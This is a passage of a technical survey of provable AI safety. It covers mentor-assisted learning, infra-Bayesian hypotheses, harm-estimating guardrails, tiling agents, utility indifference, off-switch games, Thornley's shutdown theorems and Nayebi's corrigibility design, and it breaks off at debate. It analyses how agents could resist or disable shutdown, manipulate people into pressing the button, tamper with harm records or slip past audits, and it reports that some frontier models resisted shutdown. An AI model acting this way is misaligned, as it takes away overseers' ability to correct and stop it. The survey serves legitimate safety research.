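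In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many possible states. They assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state carries over to similar ones. The agent asks the mentor for help when a state is unlike anything it has seen. The rate of questions and the average regret relative to the mentor then both go to zero.

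The bound on total regret over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees average regret of 10% after 10,000 steps when *n* is 1 and after 10²² steps when *n* is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. The similarity assumption can also fail where it matters, since a closed glass door looks much like an open doorway.

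### Regret against the user's goals

In Kosoy's theorem the agent knows the reward function. Her wider programme, the *learning-theoretic agenda*, replaces it with the user's goals, which the agent must learn. Alignment then becomes a regret bound in which *U* is the user's utility function. If that regret is close to zero, the agent does nearly as well by the user's standards as any policy could. An agent that pursues some other goal fails this test, as does one that avoids all harm by doing nothing.

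The definition doesn't include a method for meeting it. If two users behave identically but have opposite goals, no agent can have low regret for both, as with the two doors. So the agent needs evidence that connects what people do with what they want. In her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy described a hypothesised, unproved protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

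A further problem is that the real environment is much larger than the agent, so the agent can't have an exact description of it among its hypotheses. Kosoy's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the basic version. A *credal set* κ is a closed convex set of distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

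> *a*\* = the action *a* that maximises the minimum, over all θ in κ, of E_θ[reward of *a*]

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. A ticket that pays £100 if it rains is worth £30 to this agent, because in the worst case the chance is 30%. A ticket that pays £100 if it stays dry is worth £40. An ordinary Bayesian has a single probability for rain, so their prices for the two tickets would add up to £100.

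The advantage is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, includes hypotheses that specify a recommended action for each state and a lower bound on its expected reward, but leave the results of every other action open. The hospital robot might have the hypothesis "keep left in this corridor, and the expected reward is at least 0.8 whatever the visitors do". It can learn that this is true without modelling the visitors.

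The regret bound becomes weaker in exchange. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains for its own setting, the learner competes with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier target than the best result in hindsight. An agent that earns 0.8 has no regret by this measure, even if keeping left would really earn 0.95. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true but guarantees nothing. Guaranteed safe AI has the same problem with unrestricted human behaviour.

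Full infra-Bayesianism adds an offset to each probability measure. The offset records the reward at stake in events that did not happen, so that the agent doesn't abandon its original plan when it updates. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this kind of planning for finite problems. Its comparison with classical RL is mostly evidence that the planning is workable on a small scale, since an agent that plans for the worst case should do better in the worst case.

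Much of the recent work is about *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options and its choices don't change its situation, so no mistake is irreversible. The theorems about incomplete hypotheses and the theorem about irreversible mistakes are therefore still largely separate. A safety theorem for an advanced AI would need both, plus the part about the user's values.

### A pessimistic agent

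*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also combines worst-case choice with a mentor, but allows far more environments. The agent has a countable set of world models, which can include every computable model and must include the true environment μ. At each step, the agent selects models in descending order of posterior probability until their total probability reaches β, for instance 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If the mentor might do much better than that worst-case value, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent tends to defer to the mentor.

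The agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't count earlier mistakes, because it starts from the agent's current state. The protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before.

Let *E* be such an event, say a fire on the ward. The set of models then also contains μ_*E*, a copy of the true environment in which all reward stops forever once *E* happens. Until *E* happens, μ and μ_*E* predict exactly the same observations, so no data can change the ratio *c* between their probabilities. If β is close enough to 1, μ_*E* is always among the models the agent considers, and every action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter show that

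> P(the agent is ever the first to cause *E*) ≤ (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the initial probability of μ.

This result is unusual because nobody has to define harm, or even think of *E*. The agent avoids fires because it avoids anything without precedent. The drawback is that it must be extremely cautious. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of its probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a long time, which should raise *w*. But this doesn't change *c*, because the two models agree about everything the mentor does until *E* happens.

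The theorem also has an exception for the mentor's own actions. If the robot stacks bottles on a shelf until the shelf is about to give way, and the mentor adds the last one, the collapse doesn't count against the robot. Nor does the theorem cover events that have happened before. The general version of the agent can't be built, since it would need to compute with every model in the set. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an agent that practical methods could approximate.

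### The Bayesian oracle

Some of the same mathematics also applies to systems that are not agents. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that only estimates the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm. If the estimate is too high, a guardrail blocks the action. In the guaranteed safe AI framework, this is a verifier whose world model is a probability distribution over theories.

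Let *w*(τ) be the posterior probability of theory τ given the data, and *h*(τ) the probability of harm from the proposed action if τ is true. The obvious estimate is the average of *h* weighted by *w*. The cautious alternative is to find the theory τ̃ with the largest product *w* × *h* and to use its harm probability, *h*(τ̃), as the bound. Take three theories:

| Theory | Weight *w* | Harm probability *h* | Product |
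|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0077. This is below a limit of 1%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious bound is 0.5, and a guardrail that uses this bound blocks the action.

The proof that this bound is safe takes two lines. Let τ\* be the true theory. Since τ̃ has the largest product, *w*(τ\*)*h*(τ\*) ≤ *w*(τ̃)*h*(τ̃). If τ\* also has the largest weight of any theory, then *w*(τ̃) ≤ *w*(τ\*), and therefore

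> *h*(τ\*) ≤ *h*(τ̃) × *w*(τ̃)/*w*(τ\*) ≤ *h*(τ̃)

So the bound depends on the true theory having become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if there are countably many distinct theories, the true one starts with a nonzero probability, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They don't say how many observations it takes. Until then, the bound can fail. For example, if the weights of B and C were 0.099 and 0.001, B would have the largest product and the bound would be 0.02. But if C were true, the real probability of harm would be 0.5.

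An agent's observations are not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case the paper uses a different fact, which Cohen and Hutter's proof also relies on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its initial weight. The true harm probability is then at most the largest product divided by that floor. If the true theory's initial weight is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the floor is 0.005. Dividing C's product of 0.005 by this floor gives an uninformative bound of 1.

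A sharper version keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight. In the example, α must be below 0.005. C's share is 0.01, so C is kept and the bound is again 0.5. Dropping C with the same 95% confidence would require the true theory's initial weight to be above 0.2. Nobody knows which theory is true, so a designer has to guess its initial weight when setting α.

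Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten options. Rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and the bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the agent was attracted to the dangerous options. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked hardly anything and the bandit often exploded. At intermediate values, this more cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that simply used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

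Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. Taking 25 actions at that risk gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Whether the oracle's assumptions hold

The bound requires the true theory to be among those considered. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the observations best overall, and these may still be badly wrong about harm. For example, a theory that omits glass doors can describe a hospital with only one glass door very well. The bound would then hold for the hospital as the theory describes it, but the robot could still drive into the real door. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses address this problem directly, but nobody has yet combined them with the oracle into a guardrail for a large system.

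The computation must also be feasible. The bandit has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings, so a computer can check them all. For realistic theories, the proposal is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, and to search for the cautious theory with similar methods. But the proofs assume the exact posterior and a complete search. In the example above, a search that overlooks theory C returns 0.02 instead of 0.5. The paper also lists as an open problem that the AI proposing the actions might learn to find cases where the network underestimates harm.

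The oracle needs data that carry information about harm, but it doesn't need a formal definition of harm from the developer. Two theories fit such data equally well as long as the records are accurate. In one, the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that somebody has recorded harm. If someone tampers with the records, the second theory, which is wrong, starts to fit the data better. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until then, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

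That remedy also makes the guardrail more cautious. If the set contains a theory in which something terrible happens the first time a robot enters the east wing, no amount of data from the west wing will refute it. Cohen and Hutter rely on theories of this kind to prove their safety theorem. In the oracle, such theories cause false alarms, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to limit them.

### Scientist AI

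If a neural network supplies the probabilities, it could itself be dangerous, for example by understating risks in ways that serve a goal it acquired in training. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio works, is trying to rule this out with a design called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (roughly, what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aim to limit the first two.

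*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. Before training, a preparation step rewrites most text as a record of who said what. For example, "The vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote that the vaccine is safe". The network, called the Predictor, has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training rewards the Predictor only for approaching the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset, never for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail then withholds any answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event *H* by more than a set amount.

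The theorem is about which Predictor comes out of training. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* too much, compared with never answering. Sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then

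> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands is too, which proves the theorem. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies this fraction by no more than 1,000, then at most one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous Predictor. The theorem bounds only the probability of such a run and gives no protection once one has happened.

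The argument depends on *C* × *R* being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which are very unlikely to arise by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the one about *C* is weaker. A Predictor that is good at forecasting what scheming people will do needs some capacity to work through schemes, and nobody has measured how often training would cause that capacity to influence its answers. Experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

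The paper also expresses the lack of a training signal as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. For example, suppose a counter moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence the odds. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It can still steer the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out some hidden goals but not others. The paper doesn't analyse how many real-world harms have a suitable mirror image.

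Even with a perfect Predictor, Bengio and colleagues need the further assumption that the whole sequence of answers stays within the limit, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and the effects of many acceptable answers could add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of *H* by 0.01, and the increases added, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, raising a probability of one in a million to about 2%. The limit is measured by the posterior, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial questions or interactions between several Predictors.

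The designers still have to choose *H*. The paper concedes that a definition that withstands optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that *H* can be imperfect here because it isn't used in training. This is reasonable for a system that only answers questions. The theorem doesn't cover an agent placed behind the same guardrail, which will search for actions that get past it and can exploit any gap in *H*.

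## Proofs that an agent's goals and its acceptance of correction survive

Regret bounds assume that the agent keeps using the same learning procedure. An agent that can rewrite its own software, or build a more capable successor, might replace that procedure and lose its safety properties. Some researchers therefore want to prove that an agent keeps its goals through such changes. Others want to prove that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. The two aims conflict to some extent, because an agent that protects its goals from every change would also resist changes made by its overseers.

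### Löb's theorem and the rejected successor

Suppose the hospital robot reasons in a formal theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the hospital. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe. It now considers handing over to a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same *T*. The robot ought to approve, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Then:

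> If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

So *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself. If *P* is the statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent *T* can't prove its own consistency.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

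1. *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → *P*), so it also proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*).
2. *T* can confirm that any proof it contains is a proof, which gives □*L* → □□*L*. Together with step 1, this gives □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. So it proves □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*.
4. *T* has now proved *L*, so it also proves □*L*. By step 3, it proves *P*.

The robot's attempt to approve its successor goes like this:

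1. The successor takes an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. The robot can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. The robot needs to conclude that *b* really is safe, so it needs □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
3. It can't predict which *b* the successor will choose, since a faster successor is useful precisely because it finds actions the robot hasn't considered. So it needs the implication for every *b*.
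4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves the implication only for actions it already proves safe. If *T* proved it for every *b*, it would prove that driving down the stairs is safe.

The robot therefore can't approve a successor that meets exactly the standard it applies to itself. Its future self is also a successor, so the robot has the same difficulty trusting its own later decisions.

Neither of the two simple workarounds is satisfactory. The old robot could easily check each of the successor's proofs, but then the old robot could never be switched off. It could instead approve any successor that acts only on proofs in *T*, but it would do so without checking whether the results will be safe, and it would have to reject a successor with a better theory than *T*.

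### Partial escapes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. They call a design "tiling" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

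One workaround uses a stack of theories. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A robot that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before. After 100 generations, or just over three months for a robot that updates itself daily, the robot is back to using *T* and can't approve another successor this way.

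Another workaround, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the level with a variable κ. Each agent reasons at level κ and trusts its successor at level κ − 1. Because κ is unspecified, all the agents can have the same code. But the level still falls at each step, and κ doesn't correspond to anything in the world that the agent is supposed to care about.

Designs in which trust never declines have a different problem. Suppose the robot has to press a button eventually, with no deadline. If it trusts tomorrow's version to get the button pressed, it can leave the job until tomorrow. If every later version does the same, the button never gets pressed. MIRI researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

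MIRI also looked for ways to let probabilistic agents reason about themselves. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it has access to those probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about Abram Demski's research on tiling, also discusses reflective oracles, which Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and avoids paradox by answering some borderline questions at random. No computer can implement either construction exactly.

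### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) used this observation to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper's terms, one agent *trusts* another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

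Ordinary utility maximisers fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay.

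*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this incentive by evaluating every choice with the agent's original probabilities. For UDT 1.1, a version in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once, Demski and colleagues need only assume fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Suppose the robot could rewire itself so that it always turns left at the pharmacy. It could also pretend to rewire itself and then turn left by choice. Under the fairness assumption, both options are worth the same, so the robot never strictly prefers the rewiring. The assumption fails if a hospital inspects the circuits and admits only rewired robots.

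The proof is very short, but it avoids the original problem, because an agent that has planned every choice in advance doesn't need to trust an unpredictable later self. UDT 1.0 is more realistic, since it chooses each action when the situation arises, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose a green or red button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *q*, green is worth 10(1 − *q*) and red is worth 5*q*, so an agent with *q* above two thirds chooses red and has a reason to modify itself.

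Demski and colleagues therefore assume that coordination problems of this kind are absent. Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, that the environment is fair to each individual modification, and that each modification changes just one other choice. The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best one, even though it doesn't yet know which one that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

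The result improves on the proof-based designs because trust doesn't run out after a fixed number of generations. But the agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent, and a series of such changes could take it far from its original design. The theorem also covers only changes the agent chooses, not further training by its developer. Applying it to a large language model would require showing that the model maximises a fixed utility function under a fixed set of prior probabilities, which is far from how anyone builds these systems.

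Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and consider the limits on computation the main gap. An agent that can't work out every consequence of its beliefs has almost arbitrary opinions before it has time to think, and UDT would bind it to those opinions. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, partly relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent underestimates the value of those choices by at most ε, it gains at most ε from modifying itself. This part is easy to check because the original proof uses the assumption only once. The manuscript's further claims about agents that learn need independent review.

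A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* wondered whether theorists could avoid much of the difficulty by fixing the top level of the learning algorithm while the rest becomes very capable. That would make the proofs easier, but someone would have to guarantee that the agent can't alter the top level. A reply to the post dropped the Löbian approach in favour of probabilistic results, which seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions.

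A tiling theorem holds whether or not the agent's goals are good, so if the designers specify the wrong goals, the theorem guarantees that the agent has no incentive to correct them.

### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, pass this behaviour on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

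Armstrong had proposed *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for shutting down. Let *U*_N be its normal utility and *U*_S its utility for shutting down properly. The combined utility is:

> *U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U*_S + θ if somebody does,
>
> where θ = E[*U*_N | no press] − E[*U*_S | press]

If the hospital robot expects 8 from carrying on and 1 from shutting down, θ adds 7 to the value of shutting down. The robot then expects 8 either way, so it seems to have no reason to interfere with the button.

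But its overall expected utility is now E[*U*_N | no press], so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If the robot has an emergency brake that works only during shutdown, it will remove the brake to save a little battery power. It also has no reason to put a button on a helper it builds.

The robot can also gain by arranging for people to press the button. Suppose half of all days are worth 10 and half are worth 2, for an average of 6. If the robot makes sure somebody presses the button on every bad day, the days without a press are all worth 10, so its expected utility rises to 10. A designer can remove this incentive by compensating the robot for each press with what that particular day would have been worth without the press, but the robot would still neglect the brake.

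Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, therefore also requires the AI to want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work by Soares and colleagues, called the problem "wide-open" because no proposal had met all the requirements.

Holtman (2019) was more optimistic in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He used the same general idea to build a safety layer and proved that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". His agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers the agent model Holtman developed alongside a simulator, and it excludes environments with forces strong enough to break the layer.

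### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this idea with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person has information it lacks.

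Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

> 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is less than 2 when *e* is above 0.4, and the robot does better to disable the switch and act.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least ½, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better only if *e* < 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99.9% confident stops deferring to anyone who errs more than once in 1,000 decisions. The incentive to defer can therefore disappear as the robot learns, which is a serious weakness in a safety property for highly capable systems. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)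 also describes the opposite problem, in which a very uncertain robot defers so often that it is of little use.

Losing deference is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples where it isn't, because a programmer has made an error in the set of reward functions the robot considers. If every function in the set gives a positive score to delivering tablets, the robot is certain that delivery is good, and it remains certain when a nurse reaches for the off-switch. This theorem doesn't cover the case where an off-switch is most needed, because it assumes that the designers haven't made a mistake.

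In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues let the person and the robot observe different things. If the robot can see that a corridor is clear and the nurse can't, the nurse may stop a good delivery, so the robot has a reason not to ask. Giving the person more information can even make the robot less willing to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send a message about their preferences, and shows that in its model they have no incentive to lie.

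### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) contains three theorems about why the problem is hard, which apply to agents whose goals may be quite different from ours. Suppose an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or block it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists some of Thornley's conditions on the agent. Its preferences between two options don't depend on which others are available. They are also transitive, so if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*. The agent plans by reasoning backwards from the final choice. It cares only about the possible results and their probabilities, not about whether anybody tampered with the button.

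Under these conditions, a robot will block the button if it prefers that the button not be pressed, and will press it if it prefers the reverse. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference.

Exact indifference is unlikely to survive small changes in the options. Suppose the robot is indifferent between shutting down now and working another hour and making five deliveries. It then prefers an hour with six deliveries to shutting down, and prefers shutting down to an hour with four. If its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, it will have a reason to interfere with whether it is shut down in almost every situation.

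Thornley also proved that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button. With discount factor γ, a benefit of 1 at every future step is worth γ/(1 − γ) now. The robot would therefore give up as much as 9 now to keep that benefit if γ = 0.9, and as much as 999 if γ = 0.999. Agents that plan far ahead are more useful, so developers have a commercial incentive to build the agents that resist correction most.

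Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposed agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such a robot prefers six deliveries in an hour to five, but has no preference between working one hour and working eight, even if a delivery is added to the longer day. With some further conditions, Thornley proved that the agent ignores the probabilities of different lengths, and so won't give up anything it values to change them. By the same reasoning, though, it won't give up anything to repair a broken shutdown button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, combined with uncertainty about what people want.

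Another option is to reject the condition that only results matter. A robot could dislike tampering for its own sake, even when it would lead to a result the robot prefers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes that some natural responses to Thornley reject this condition and others don't need to. The designer then has to define tampering, which is difficult because it could include persuading a visitor to stand in front of the button.

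*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) drops the requirement that the agent must not cause its own shutdown. An agent whose final goal is to be shut down will switch itself off if it escapes human control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks, but a corrigibility theorem would have to rule out such behavior.

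The theorems don't imply that an agent with incomplete or intransitive preferences is safe. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in a 2026 paper that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. Nobody has shown that those models satisfy Thornley's conditions.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. He adds messages to the partially observable off-switch game and gives the agent five utilities. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the first four take priority over the task. The example weights below satisfy his conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the impact score is either 0 or −1.

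| Component | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 43 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, otherwise negative | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent's move leaves a set of other measures unchanged, otherwise negative | 21 |
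| Task | From −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the robot acts without approval, it loses 2 × 43 = 86 on deference. It could gain at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 85. So it always waits, however confident it is and however often the overseer is wrong, which fixes the main weakness of the original off-switch game. Nayebi applies the same argument to lying and to high-impact moves.

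The theorem is true largely because the design rewards the agent for waiting. The proof also assumes that in this game the switch is safe whenever the robot waits, but an overseer might approve a delivery that happens to cut the switch's cable. Finally, it requires that a truthful message with zero measured impact always be available.

Nayebi contrasts his design with an agent that maximises a single reward. He proves an impossibility result for such an agent: if it can overwrite its reward with a larger constant, maximising reward leads it to do so and to avoid shutdown. His own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum, but the result does not apply to it because of what the sum rewards and because his game has no action that overwrites the sum. The 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for changing the agent's values and claims a "complete formal solution to corrigibility in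 the off-switch game". This claim is narrower than the earlier version's claim of an implementable framework, and closer to what he proves.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee that people benefit. If an overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible robot will ask permission and then carry out harmful actions. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the overseer refuses whenever the expected value of acting is lower than that of shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

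He also allows for imperfect learning. With the weights above, the probability that the robot acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most about 2.3ε, where ε is the gap between its policy and the best one, plus four times the error in its learned utility. Keeping this probability below 1% requires ε to be below about 0.004, on a utility scale from −119 to 75. Wider gaps between the weights can make this easier. The greater difficulty is that the theorem requires a bound on the error in *every* possible history. The paper's abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which can be tiny even if the learned utility is badly wrong about glass doors.

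The multi-round version is much weaker. The immediate gain from waiting has to outweigh anything the robot might lose later, and Nayebi's choice of weights can ensure this only if the discount factor is below about one third. At one third, a reward two steps away counts a ninth as much as one now. For more patient agents, he suggests clipping rewards, but clipping them all to the same range shrinks the immediate gain along with the later losses, so it can't help once the discount factor reaches one half.

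The bound on failure also grows quickly with time. At a discount factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the error term by about 73,000. A separate result covers the gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents as a meter running from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never breaks the rules, the upper bound on the probability that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every agent the robot creates inherits the five utilities, so it does not prove that successors are corrigible. A tiling theorem would have to prove that kind of inheritance.

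### What a verifier can decide

If an attacker changes the agent, the original proof no longer applies, so someone has to verify the modified version. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can do this for every agent and environment, as Rice's theorem would suggest. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program and misbehaves if it finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

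Nayebi states that if the verifier looks only at the first *H* steps, a randomised algorithm can decide safety in polynomial time without revealing private details of the agent. He defines safety as a misbehaviour probability of exactly zero, which looks too strict for such an algorithm to decide. For example, an agent could guess random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave if they make it true. This agent is safe only if the formula has no solution, and no known polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, decides this for every formula. A practical audit would have to tolerate a small probability of misbehaviour, like the 3/*n* bound from *n* clean trips.

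Nayebi has in mind a horizon of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a typical adversarial test. An agent that misbehaves only after that point will pass. In his workshop slides, Nayebi (2026) therefore recommends repeated audits. Each audit has to start from the agent's current state, including everything it has stored in memory since the last one.

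## Proofs that honest answers win a debate under limited checking

A corrigible agent lets its overseer make the final decision, which helps only if the overseer can tell a good proposal from a bad one. A nurse can judge whether a robot should enter a room, but nobody has time to check every line of a large program written by an AI. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work *scalable oversight*. They want to prove that honesty is the winning strategy in a game where one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person with little time decides who won. The judge would then end up with correct answers.

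Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this game, called *debate*, in 2018. They proved that it lets a judge with little time settle problems that take an enormous amount of computation, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose system A reports the result of a calculation with 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, and system B disputes it.

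1. A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through.
2. B picks the half in which it claims A made a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the half B picked. After 20 rounds, a single step is left.
4. The judge carries out that step and compares the outcome with A's claim.

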